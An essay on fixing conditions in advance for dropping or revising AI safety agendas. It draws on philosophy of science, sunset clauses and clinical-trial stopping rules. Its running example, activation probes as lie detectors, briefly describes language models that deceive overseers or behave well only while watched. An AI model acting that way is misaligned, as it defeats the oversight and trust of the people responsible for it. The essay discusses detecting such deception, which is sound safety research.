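# Setting Conditions in Advance for Dropping or Revising an AI Safety Agenda

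## What is an abandonment condition, and why set one in advance?

An AI safety agenda is a sustained line of research or policy, larger than any one experiment or rule, whose backers share assumptions about what will reduce risk from artificial intelligence. It can continue after the hopes that started it have faded. An abandonment condition is the backers' statement, made before the evidence is in, of what would lead them to drop or revise the agenda. Scientists, research managers, legislators and AI companies use similar conditions, mostly under other names.

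One agenda tries to detect deception by reading a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from those numbers whether the model is lying. The attraction is that a capable model that aimed to deceive its overseers could behave well for as long as they were watching. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how developers could run a reliable detector during safety tests and after release, and could use it in training to make models deceive less. A laboratory that works on probes might write in 2026:

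> We will stop work on probes as lie detectors if, by the end of 2028, no probe can catch 90% of the lies AI models tell about their own goals while flagging no more than 1% of honest answers.

The sentence is an invented example with arbitrary numbers. Although incomplete, it counts as an abandonment condition because it ties a decision to a result that nobody has seen yet.

### The parts of a complete condition

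A complete condition has seven parts: the claim at stake, the observation that bears on it, the threshold, the date, the judge, the action that follows and the procedure for changing the condition. The laboratory's sentence has a threshold, a date and an action. It states the claim and the observation only vaguely, and it has no judge and no procedure for changes.

The claim needs to be stated more precisely than it usually is. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have a narrower target, which they call knowing falsehoods. These are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever it intends by them. A probe could detect knowing falsehoods well and still miss a model that misleads people with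 true statements. Backers who never wrote down which target they meant can switch from one to the other after a bad result, perhaps without noticing.

The observation is a test of a lie detector, which requires examples that everyone accepts as lies or as honest answers. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be answering by reflex. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. When the labels are this uncertain, a poor score may be due to the test as much as to the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this by specifying when they will treat a model as believing a statement. They do so when the conversation contains clear evidence for it, when the model asserts it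 once the pressure to lie has gone, or when the model has done well on training data that it could not have mastered without taking the statement as true. A judge could apply these criteria, though they are open to dispute.

A threshold for a lie detector needs both a detection rate and a false positive rate, since a probe that flags everything catches every lie. In other conditions, the usual problem is vague wording. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses a promise about models that would give a malicious amateur a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its notes suggest that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent, and describe the amateur as having perhaps $50,000 and six months. Those details give people who disagree about whether a model has crossed the line a way to settle it.

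Without a date, the laboratory's condition would never take effect, because someone could always say that no probe can do it yet. The judge matters most in borderline cases, such as a probe that catches 89 per cent of the lies, or a test set that turns out to contain mislabelled answers. If the condition names "we" as the judge, the people with most to lose from stopping will decide those cases. The action can be milder than stopping, such as halving the budget or keeping probes for other uses. But a promise only to "reconsider" would let the laboratory carry on as before.

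The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a registry of study plans, offers a good model for changing an abandonment condition. It advises researchers who alter a plan to keep the original, link to it from the new version and state what they changed and why. The Center's *Preregistration plan not prison* explains that this record lets other people judge whether the changes introduced bias.

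### Four devices

Pre-registration means recording hypotheses and an analysis plan, with a date, before seeing the data. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, quotes a definition in which the plan is "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analysed". In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the article in principle before the results exist.

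A kill criterion is an abandonment condition that a research manager or funder sets for a project. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, has popularised a simple form: if I have, or have not, reached a certain state by a certain date, I will quit (Wharton Global Youth, *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit*).

A sunset clause makes a law or agency expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In Texas, an agency ceases to exist on its date unless legislators pass a bill to continue it, usually for 12 more years, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?*. A review clause is weaker because it requires officials to evaluate the law by a set date but leaves the law in force whatever they find.

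A revision trigger is an event or date that obliges an organisation to reconsider a policy, such as a frontier safety policy, which is an AI developer's published framework for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or delay work until it does. The level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. It differs from a revision trigger because crossing it requires the developer to apply its policy, not to reconsider it.

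| Device | Fixed in advance | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Hypotheses and analysis plan | The researchers, and the journal too for a Registered Report | The plan stays on record and nothing follows |
| Kill criterion | A state and a date | The research manager or funder | The project continues |
| Sunset clause | An expiry date | The legislature | The law or agency ends |
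| Revision trigger | An event or date that reopens the policy | The organisation that owns the policy | The old policy stays in force |

These devices differ most in the last column. A sunset clause is the only one that ends something if nobody acts. The laboratory could use the same approach by having its probe funding stop at the end of 2028 unless an outside panel finds that some probe has met the threshold. The numbers would be the same, but the people who wanted to continue would now have to make the case for it, and a good agenda might lapse because the panel never met. Pre-registration differs from the other devices because it settles how researchers will interpret a result but not what anyone will do about it. A pre-registered study can therefore supply the observation for an abandonment condition without being one.

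### Projects, agendas and policies

A project is a bounded piece of work, such as an experiment or paper, and dropping one often loses little. Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, reports starting probably five times as many papers as he finishes, and recommends beginning with the part most likely to fail. An agenda spans many projects and is held together by a shared assumption, here that deception leaves a readable trace in a model's activations. A policy is a rule or set of rules that a company or government has put into force. It binds people who may never have accepted the assumptions behind it, and withdrawing it can remove a protection that others have come to rely on. The same evidence can therefore justify dropping a project but not withdrawing a policy.

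A failed project is rarely enough reason to drop an agenda, because it tests the agenda's shared assumption together with many others, such as that the training data were varied enough, the probe was flexible enough and the labels were right. For example, Cooney and colleagues tried probes on models with a hidden goal and found them ineffective. Hollinsworth and colleagues later assembled a much larger set of examples, built a probe that reads many layers and many words at once, and got probes to work in the same setting, so a laboratory that had dropped the agenda because of the first paper would have done so too soon.

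This reasoning can continue indefinitely, because there is always a larger dataset to collect. The philosopher Karl Popper asked scientists to state in advance what would refute a theory, partly to keep them from protecting it in this way. An abandonment condition for an agenda has to refer to the best result that several serious attempts have reached by a set date, which is why the laboratory's sentence uses "no probe" rather than "our probe". The condition should also specify how many attempts are enough, so that the agenda doesn't fail merely because few people tried.

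### Goalpost-moving and honest revision

Goalpost-moving means changing the standard after seeing the evidence to avoid an unwelcome verdict. People also change standards for good reasons, and the two can look alike from outside. Three checks help tell them apart.

One test of a change to an abandonment condition is whether the agenda's backers made it before or after they knew the result. This is fairly easy to tell for a single study. The Center for Open Science lets researchers replace a plan until they begin to analyse the data, and it counts even calculating summary statistics as analysis. After that, they should still run and report the original analysis and label anything new as exploratory. The timing is harder to judge for an agenda, because results arrive over years and from other laboratories as well as the backers' own. A sensible condition would therefore include a date after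 which nobody may amend it.

*Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting departures from pre-registered plans, says that a plan can keep its value even when researchers depart from it, as long as they document the departures well and report them openly. Readers who can see both the old standard and the new one can work out which results would have passed under each.

One check on a new standard is whether it still allows failure. Suppose that probes miss the target in 2028 and the laboratory announces that their real purpose was always to contribute to a layered defence. Almost any score would satisfy that. The check is based on Mayo's idea of severity. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. A standard that every outcome would meet has no severity, even if the backers adopted it early and in public.

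The checks can give different results, and a late change is sometimes an improvement. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that departing from a plan can make a test more severe as well as less severe, and lists errors in the plan and unforeseen events among the reasons to depart from it. If the judge found after the test that a third of the supposed lies were role-play, relabelling them would make the verdict more trustworthy, whatever it turned out to be. Mayo goes further and denies that a claim must come before the data. In Mayo's example, a dent in a 1976 Camaro prompts a search for a car whose tail fin matches it. The dent was used both to identify the culprit and to test that identification, but the test was still a good one because the wrong kind of fin could hardly have fitted. After a late change, however, the backers have to show that they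 would have made the same correction if the result had pleased them.

### Two rival claims

Supporters of abandonment conditions argue that people who have put years into an agenda are prone to escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Their remedy is to choose the conditions for stopping earlier. The podcast Coaching for Leaders advises setting these "kill criteria" when emotions are less likely to sway the decision. A public goal or deadline can also act as a forcing function, pushing an organisation to do work it would otherwise postpone. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission says that, in its own process, an agency's approaching expiry gives legislators a strong incentive to examine it closely.

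In research, the hope is that setting an abandonment condition in advance will improve research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and approaches to pursue and when to stop. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. *My Research Process*, a guide for newer researchers, extends it to decisions throughout a project, including when to dig deeper and when to move on. The guide explains that taste is hard to acquire because feedback on a strategic choice can take months or years, so a researcher sees few examples in a career. This applies directly to agendas. The guide advises researchers to write down predictions, check them and ask what went wrong. An abandonment condition is a prediction of this kind about a whole agenda, and it may help researchers learn a clear lesson from an outcome they would otherwise remember as neater than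 it was.

For policy, the benefit would be policy learning, which means changing a policy because of evidence about how it or its alternatives worked. Changes made for other reasons don't count, such as when a legislature lets a law lapse because it ran out of time, or a company loosens a rule because a competitor has shipped a product.

Sceptics claim that such conditions mostly lead people to change the criteria once the agenda is at risk of failing them. The people who write a condition usually want the agenda to survive, so they have reason to choose a threshold they expect to pass, and they know the subject well enough to explain away a failure. Some commitments also include an escape clause, which lets the parties set the commitment aside in named circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a developer that may stop complying if a rival outside the commitments is close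 to building more capable models. Such a clause may be prudent, but it also gives the developer a say in when the commitment applies. The Mercatus Center calls the review process for sunset clauses "a pawn in a bigger power game", though one that can have good side effects. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Popperian Severity* (2024) argues that once researchers may deviate from their plans, pre-registration does not make it easier for others to judge how severe a test was. If the sceptics are right, a condition could do harm, because an agenda that fails its condition and continues with a respectable explanation may look more rigorous than one that never had a condition.

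Neither side expects conditions to stay fixed. Russell's *‘Goals Should Come With a Warning’* reports Duke's advice to keep re-evaluating kill criteria and to set new ones as the world changes. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) likewise treats capability thresholds as educated guesses for developers to refine. So we can't tell which side is right by counting revisions. It would support the advocates' claim if a condition came due and made the people who set it stop or change course when they would otherwise have carried on. If the sceptics are right, revisions should cluster after bad results and nearly always make the standard easier to meet.

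## Can a research programme say in advance what would refute it?

In Vienna in 1919, Karl Popper came to think that theorists should state in advance what would refute their theories, because some theories seemed to him to explain too much. In *Science*, a lecture that became the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that no behaviour could count against the theory. It could explain why a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, since he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and also why a man gives his life trying to save the child, since he needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

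Einstein's theory of gravitation, unlike Adler's psychological theory, made a risky prediction. It implied that the sun bends starlight, so during an eclipse stars near the sun should appear slightly further from it than they otherwise would. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found no such shift in 1919, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that observations support a theory only when people make them to test it, and that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He asked which responses from patients would persuade a psychoanalyst that psychoanalysis itself was wrong, rather than just one diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever discussed this question.

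Popper asked for two parts of an abandonment condition, the claim and the observation. He didn't ask for a date, since a prediction like Einstein's succeeds or fails when somebody checks it. Popper also argued that Marx's early predictions were testable and failed, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He called this kind of goalpost-moving a "conventionalist stratagem". He accepted that it is always possible, but said it lowers the theory's scientific status.

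### Blaming something else

Such rescues are always possible because a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), an entry on a Hungarian-born philosopher who built his account of science around the problem, explains it with Newton's mechanics. Newton's laws do not tell an astronomer what will appear in the night sky. For that the astronomer also needs assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. A failed prediction therefore has this form:

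1. If theory T and assumptions A₁, A₂ … Aₙ are all true, we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. So at least one of T, A₁, A₂ … Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the statements used to derive it is false, and scientists must choose which to give up. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines astronomers who test a theory of gravity on bodies that only a radio telescope can detect. If the observed positions differ from the predicted ones, the astronomers can reject the theory of gravity or the theory of how the telescope works.

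Lakatos used to tell a longer story in his lectures, about an astronomer who never has to give up Newton's laws. A planet strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts, so the astronomer proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. Bigger telescopes show nothing. The astronomer then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet, and sends up a satellite to find the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud either, the astronomer can still say that its instruments rested on a bad theory.

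Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat everything except the theory under test as settled for the time being, so that a failure counts against the theory. Supporters of rival theories of consciousness have since tried something similar in registered tests. But the agreed assumptions can still be false, and anyone who later finds that an instrument used in the test was faulty has a good reason to reconsider the result.

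### Lakatos's alternative

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) asked the Newtonians the question Popper had put to psychoanalysts. What observation would convince them that Newtonian dynamics and the law of gravitation were wrong, and not just one particular Newtonian explanation? He thought that they could hardly have answered. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun drifts in a way that Newton's mechanics could not account for. Astronomers knew this for decades and kept the mechanics until Einstein offered something better. If psychoanalysts were dishonest because they could not name a refutation, the Newtonians were too, and Lakatos concluded instead that Popper's standard was wrong.

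His own account replaces the single theory with the research programme, a series of theories that share some central claims, which is close to what we call an agenda. The central claims are the hard core, which supporters agree not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Supporters respond to failures by changing the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core, such as the number of planets or the accuracy of a telescope.

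A programme also has a plan for which problems to tackle next. Lakatos describes how Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, a model that his own third law ruled out. He then let the sun and planet revolve around a common centre, added more planets, gave them size and spin, and only later worked on the forces between them. Everyone involved knew that the early versions were false and roughly how later ones would differ, so it would have made no sense to set a condition that required abandoning the programme when the first version failed.

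Supporters of a programme may change the belt, but Lakatos calls the programme progressive only if each new version predicts something the previous one did not, and if such predictions come true at least now and then. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades ahead, and it came back after both men were dead. A programme degenerates when its supporters only explain facts after the event, which is how Lakatos saw Marxist explanations of the risings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956. By this standard the astronomer with the dust cloud is doing well, because each excuse predicts something new that people can look for with an instrument.

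Nineteenth-century astronomers tried this kind of rescue twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later made an equally respectable proposal that another unseen planet explained Mercury's drift, but nobody ever found this planet, which came to be called Vulcan. An astronomer could easily have set a condition for abandoning Vulcan, such as failure to find it in a given region of sky with a telescope of a given size by a given date, but no Newtonian could have set one for abandoning Newton's theory. Similarly, an agenda's backers can usually say what would make them give up a particular assumption in the belt, but find it much harder to say what would make them give up the core.

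### Why Lakatos would not judge a programme at once

Lakatos denied that there could be "instant rationality" about research programmes. All of them have unexplained failures from the start, so a failure can't by itself distinguish good programmes from bad ones. For example, if the earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838 because it was too small for earlier instruments.

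In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades inventing better ways to purify them. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had worked on the programme himself, declared the idea without foundation and gave it up. Half a century later Ernest Rutherford's school found that two forms of an element can behave identically in chemical reactions but differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Lakatos treats this as a triumph for Prout's programme and says there had never been a reason to eliminate it.

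The case supports persistence less than that suggests. Chemical purification could never have separated the two kinds of chlorine, so Stas was right to stop purifying it, even though he was wrong about atomic weights. Lakatos himself says that the breakthrough was a side-result of a distant programme, and that Prout's followers lacked the imagination to try physical methods such as strong centrifuges.

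Lakatos's own standard needed a late change too. Under his first definition of progress, a prediction counted only if it concerned a fact nobody knew yet, so Einstein got no credit for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit. Lakatos and Elie Zahar then amended the definition so that a known fact counts if the programme's core was not designed to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this may look suspiciously convenient but calls it an improvement. I think that's right, because the amended rule still gives no credit for predicting a fact that the theory was built around.

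### Why not wait a little longer?

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, replied in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970). He argued that a standard which gives programmes time to recover has practical force only if it sets a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the beginning of a long advance. But any limit is open to the objection Lakatos himself made against Popper: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Astronomers took 295 years to detect the shift in the stars that Copernicus's theory predicted, so a 290-year limit would have made them give up too soon.

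Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with telling people what to do. Scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit its poor record. A condition set in advance can therefore be useful even if it cannot make anyone stop, because it can still oblige the programme's backers to publish its record. But Lakatos also said that journals should refuse these scientists' papers and that research foundations should refuse them money. A foundation has to decide when to refuse, and for that it needs the time limit that Lakatos had declined to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares appraisal without consequences to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and describes Feyerabend's dilemma as still an open problem for Lakatos's account.

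In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating in comparison with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that children had scored far higher than their parents' or grandparents' generation, a gap that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead. A foundation that had accepted Urbach's appraisal and followed Lakatos's advice would have stopped funding the environmental programme, which recovered thirteen years later.

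Unlimited patience with a theory is also a problem, and researchers who never test a theory never have to decide how long to wait for it. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, complains that psychologists seldom put their theories at risk and then revise or discard them. He cites a review which found that only 15 per cent of articles in a leading psychology journal between 2009 and 2019 explicitly tested predictions derived from a theory.

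Dropping a programme only when a better one exists would avoid the need for a date, but it would be a poor rule for funders. They would have to keep paying for a failing idea until someone thought of a better one, when they could be paying someone to look for it. Some readers think Lakatos held this rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts it, because he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism whether or not anyone had a better theory of capitalism's future.

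### Accepting an idea and working on it

A better reply to Feyerabend starts from the distinction the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means spending time working on it. A scientist may pursue a young theory that is making rapid progress while still accepting its older rival, and may accept a theory without pursuing it because it has no interesting work left in it.

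If an abandonment condition is a rule about pursuit, the answer to Feyerabend's question of why we shouldn't wait a little longer is that the people and money could be used elsewhere. The date is still arbitrary, since a year earlier or later might have served as well, but so is the pass mark in an examination. Stas's decision also makes more sense on this view. Chemists who had agreed to stop purifying chlorine if its measured atomic weight had not changed by 1860 would have avoided wasted work, and would have been misled only if they had read the condition as a verdict on Prout's idea.

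On this reply, meeting such a condition shows the backers that their effort is probably better spent elsewhere, but it doesn't refute the agenda, and critics who announce that it does are claiming too much. The reply also leaves open where to set the date, which depends on how bad it would be to stop wrongly and how bad it would be to waste a year. And when the date arrives, the backers can still ask for more time, usually with a plausible explanation that one of their assumptions was faulty.

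Following Lakatos's idea of progress, the backers could then get an extension only if their explanation of the failure predicts something new that can be checked by a second date. Le Verrier would have been given time to look for Vulcan, but no more after the search failed unless he had another prediction to offer. An inventive team could still get several extensions in a row, as the astronomer with the dust cloud did, but it would have to risk being wrong each time.

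### When a whole field quits

Stas could stop working on Prout's programme without ending it because other chemists carried on. Lakatos wrote that setbacks lead most individual scientists to shelve a programme and move to one where successes come more easily, and that only a naive follower of Popper would conclude that the programme had been eliminated. He did not address what happens if all the scientists leave at once.

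The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied this with computer models, beginning with *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* in 2007. Simulated researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They start with different degrees of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, they give a batch of patients whichever treatment they think is better. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to revise their confidence based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. In some runs the researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone sees everyone's results.

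Suppose the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the new treatment will still produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time. If a few unlucky batches come early and everyone sees them, everyone may lose confidence and go back to the old treatment. Nobody is then collecting data on the new treatment, so nobody can discover the mistake. In a ring, bad results spread slowly, and somebody on the far side keeps trying the new treatment. Zollman found that the ring settled on the better treatment more often than the fully connected group, but took longer. Researchers who wrongly favour the new treatment tend to discover their mistake, because they keep collecting data on it.

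In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman connects the model to research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected bacteria. In 1954 the physician E. D. Palmer published a large study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. He found no sign of bacteria, and most researchers turned their attention to stomach acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was involved. Palmer had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, so his conclusion depended on a faulty assumption of the kind Duhem had in mind.

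Zollman's later paper also suggests a drawback to researchers giving way promptly. If the simulated researchers start with very strong opinions, some of them keep testing the unpopular treatment even when everyone hears all the results, and the group does better for it. So a few people who explain away bad results may be useful to their field. But when Zollman combined strong opinions with poor communication, the researchers kept disagreeing indefinitely instead of settling on the better treatment.

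How far this applies to real research is disputed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, that poor communication helps only in some settings of the model, where the problem is hard because there are few researchers, small batches of data or a small difference between the treatments. In other settings, nearly every group finds the better treatment, and the fully connected group finds it sooner. For example, if the new treatment worked 60 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 patients would practically never produce fewer than 500 successes, so there would be no unlucky result to mislead the group. They warn against using the model to advise real scientific communities without knowing which settings those communities resemble.

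Their reply limits the result, but the worry remains for young agendas, which often have few teams and tests that are hard to interpret. A single team in such a field can reasonably adopt a strict abandonment condition, because if it stops wrongly, the others may produce the evidence that brings it back. A funder who pays for most of the field can't rely on that. If every team ties the same condition to the best result anyone has achieved, they will all quit on the same day. To avoid this, the teams could choose different dates, or a funder could keep one small group working after the rest have stopped, with an end date of its own.

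## When does a rule fixed in advance beat later judgment?

How long a team should persist with an agenda depends on how likely the agenda is to work, how informative each result is and what else the team could be doing. Suppose a team thinks its agenda has a 30 per cent chance of being workable and sets a milestone of the same difficulty every year. The team would meet the milestone 70 per cent of the time if the agenda is workable and 20 per cent if it isn't, because an unworkable agenda can still pass by luck or through careless testing.

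Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agenda is workable after a failure. Out of 1,000 agendas like this one, 300 are workable and 700 are not. In the first year, 90 of the workable agendas and 560 of the unworkable ones fail, so 90 of the 650 agendas that fail are workable, or 13.8 per cent. In the second year, 27 of those 90 fail again, along with 448 of the 560, so 27 of the 475 agendas that fail twice are workable, or 5.7 per cent. If the team's next-best option is worth as much as an agenda with a 10 per cent chance of being workable, the team should continue after one failure and stop after two.

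A team that follows this rule will sometimes be wrong. Nine per cent of workable agendas fail in both years, so the team would drop them, and 36 per cent of unworkable ones pass at least once, so the team would keep them. A more or less patient rule only exchanges one error for the other:

| The team stops if it fails | Workable agendas it drops | Unworkable agendas it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| the first milestone | 30% | 20% |
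| the first two | 9% | 36% |
| the first three | 2.7% | 49% |

Feyerabend's question of why not wait a little longer has a numerical answer here. After two failures, the team has a 23 per cent chance of passing a third milestone, and a pass would bring the agenda back up to 17 per cent. Trying once more before deciding is worth about as much as an agenda with an 11.7 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent for switching now. The team should continue for a third year only if the resources it would use are worth less than that small gain.

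The calculation also assumes that each year's result is independent evidence. If the team runs the same faulty test twice, the second failure adds almost no evidence, and the chance stays near 13.8 per cent. A good abandonment condition would therefore require failures on tests that could go wrong for different reasons.

### The cost of a lower bar

Now suppose the team makes the milestone easier, so that workable agendas pass 90 per cent of the time and unworkable ones 60 per cent. A pass then raises the chance that the agenda is workable from 30 per cent to only 39 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under the old milestone. If the team still waits for two failures before dropping an agenda, it will keep 84 per cent of unworkable ones.

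An easy milestone can still be useful, because failing it is a worse sign than failing a hard one. One failure lowers the chance from 30 per cent to 9.7 per cent, just below the value of the team's next-best option, so the team should stop at once. A team that chooses an easier milestone in advance can offset some of the damage by allowing itself fewer failures.

Lowering the milestone after seeing the result is worse. Suppose both milestones are on the same scale and the team's result falls between them, missing the old one but meeting the new one. If workable agendas produce such a result 20 per cent of the time and unworkable ones 40 per cent, the result lowers the chance that the agenda is workable to about 18 per cent. An outsider who hears only that the team passed its milestone would put that chance at 39 per cent.

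### Looking more than once

A team can get a similar effect without changing the milestone, by trying every year and counting only the passes. Over five years, 67 per cent of unworkable agendas pass at least once. An agenda with one pass and four failures has only a 2.9 per cent chance of being workable, but its backers can truthfully say it met its milestone.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because clinical researchers usually look at a trial's results while patients are still joining. They often judge the difference between two treatments by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally good. If they look once and announce a difference whenever the p-value is below 0.05, they will be wrong in 5 per cent of trials of equally good treatments. With five equally spaced looks, this rises to 14.2 per cent, according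 to SISCER's *Lecture 4*, from a University of Washington course on trial monitoring. With ten looks, it is 19.3 per cent. Five unrelated tests would give 22.6 per cent, more than five looks do, because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with explaining this to doctors in a two-page note. The note took time to have an effect. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reported that most cancer trials still had no predetermined stopping rule.

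The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. Pocock proposed using the same strict threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts extremely strict and relaxes. With five looks, their rule at look k requires a difference of 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors, where a standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values:

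| Look | Standard errors (O'Brien-Fleming) | p-value (O'Brien-Fleming) | p-value (Pocock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 0.0158 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 0.0158 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.0085 | 0.0158 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.0228 | 0.0158 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.0417 | 0.0158 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but requires a stricter test at the end, and according to SISCER, Pocock himself recommends against using it. DeMets and Lan (1994) add in *Interim Analysis* that the first patients in a trial are not always like the later ones, which is another reason to be strict early. The first few results of a young agenda are probably unrepresentative too, so one good or bad year should not settle anything unless it is extreme.

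These rules originally required researchers to fix the number of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets later found that researchers could leave the number open if they fixed a plan for how fast to use up the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm as data arrive. DeMets and Lan report that, under the usual plans, looking more often when results come close to the threshold makes very little difference to the rate of false alarms, although someone who tried as hard as possible to exploit a badly chosen plan could double it. So researchers can keep some freedom over timing without much risk, provided that they fix the standard of evidence.

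### Judgment in clinical trials

An outside committee, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the interim results and advises whether to stop. Its members are experts who don't help run the trial, and according to SISCER the sponsor almost always accepts their advice. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, recommends that researchers state beforehand who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision.

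The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what such a board can get wrong. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and some thought it unethical to withhold them. The investigators were so sure the drugs helped that they proposed testing only for a benefit. In September 1988 the board approved a plan with equally strict thresholds for benefit and harm, and then looked at the data without knowing which group was taking the drugs. Three of 576 patients in one group had died suddenly or gone into cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. The board decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the drugs.

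The harm threshold was not yet in force, but SISCER calculates that these results would have crossed it. The small numbers were a poor reason to wait, because the threshold already allowed for them. By the next meeting, in April 1989, the second group had had another 16 of these events and the first group another 10. The board then learned that the second group was on the drugs, and stopped two of the three. An agenda's backers could make the investigators' mistake if they plan only for their work being useless and not for it doing harm.

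Boards also have good reasons to consider more than the threshold. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, the results crossed the O'Brien-Fleming threshold at the sixth of seven planned looks. DeMets and Lan write that the board still discussed at length whether to stop, partly because a shorter trial could not show whether patients should take the drug for five years or more. The board used the threshold as a guide and stopped the trial almost a year early.

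Trials also have futility rules, which are the closest thing in medicine to an abandonment condition. These rules define when a trial has become unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes one common method. Statisticians use the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients to calculate the chance of a significant result at the end. The board considers stopping if this chance falls below a limit set in advance, typically between 10 and 20 per cent. One board stopped a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke for futility when 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients had joined. About 20.5 per cent of patients did well with the intensive treatment and 21.6 per cent with the standard one.

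Choosing the limit involves the same trade-off between errors as the team's choice between one failure and three. *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* compares two limits on the p-value for a benefit. Stopping whenever it is above 0.2 ends too many trials of useful treatments, while waiting until it is above 0.8 rarely ends trials of useless ones. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* warns that a futility finding may be due to a badly designed trial rather than a bad treatment.

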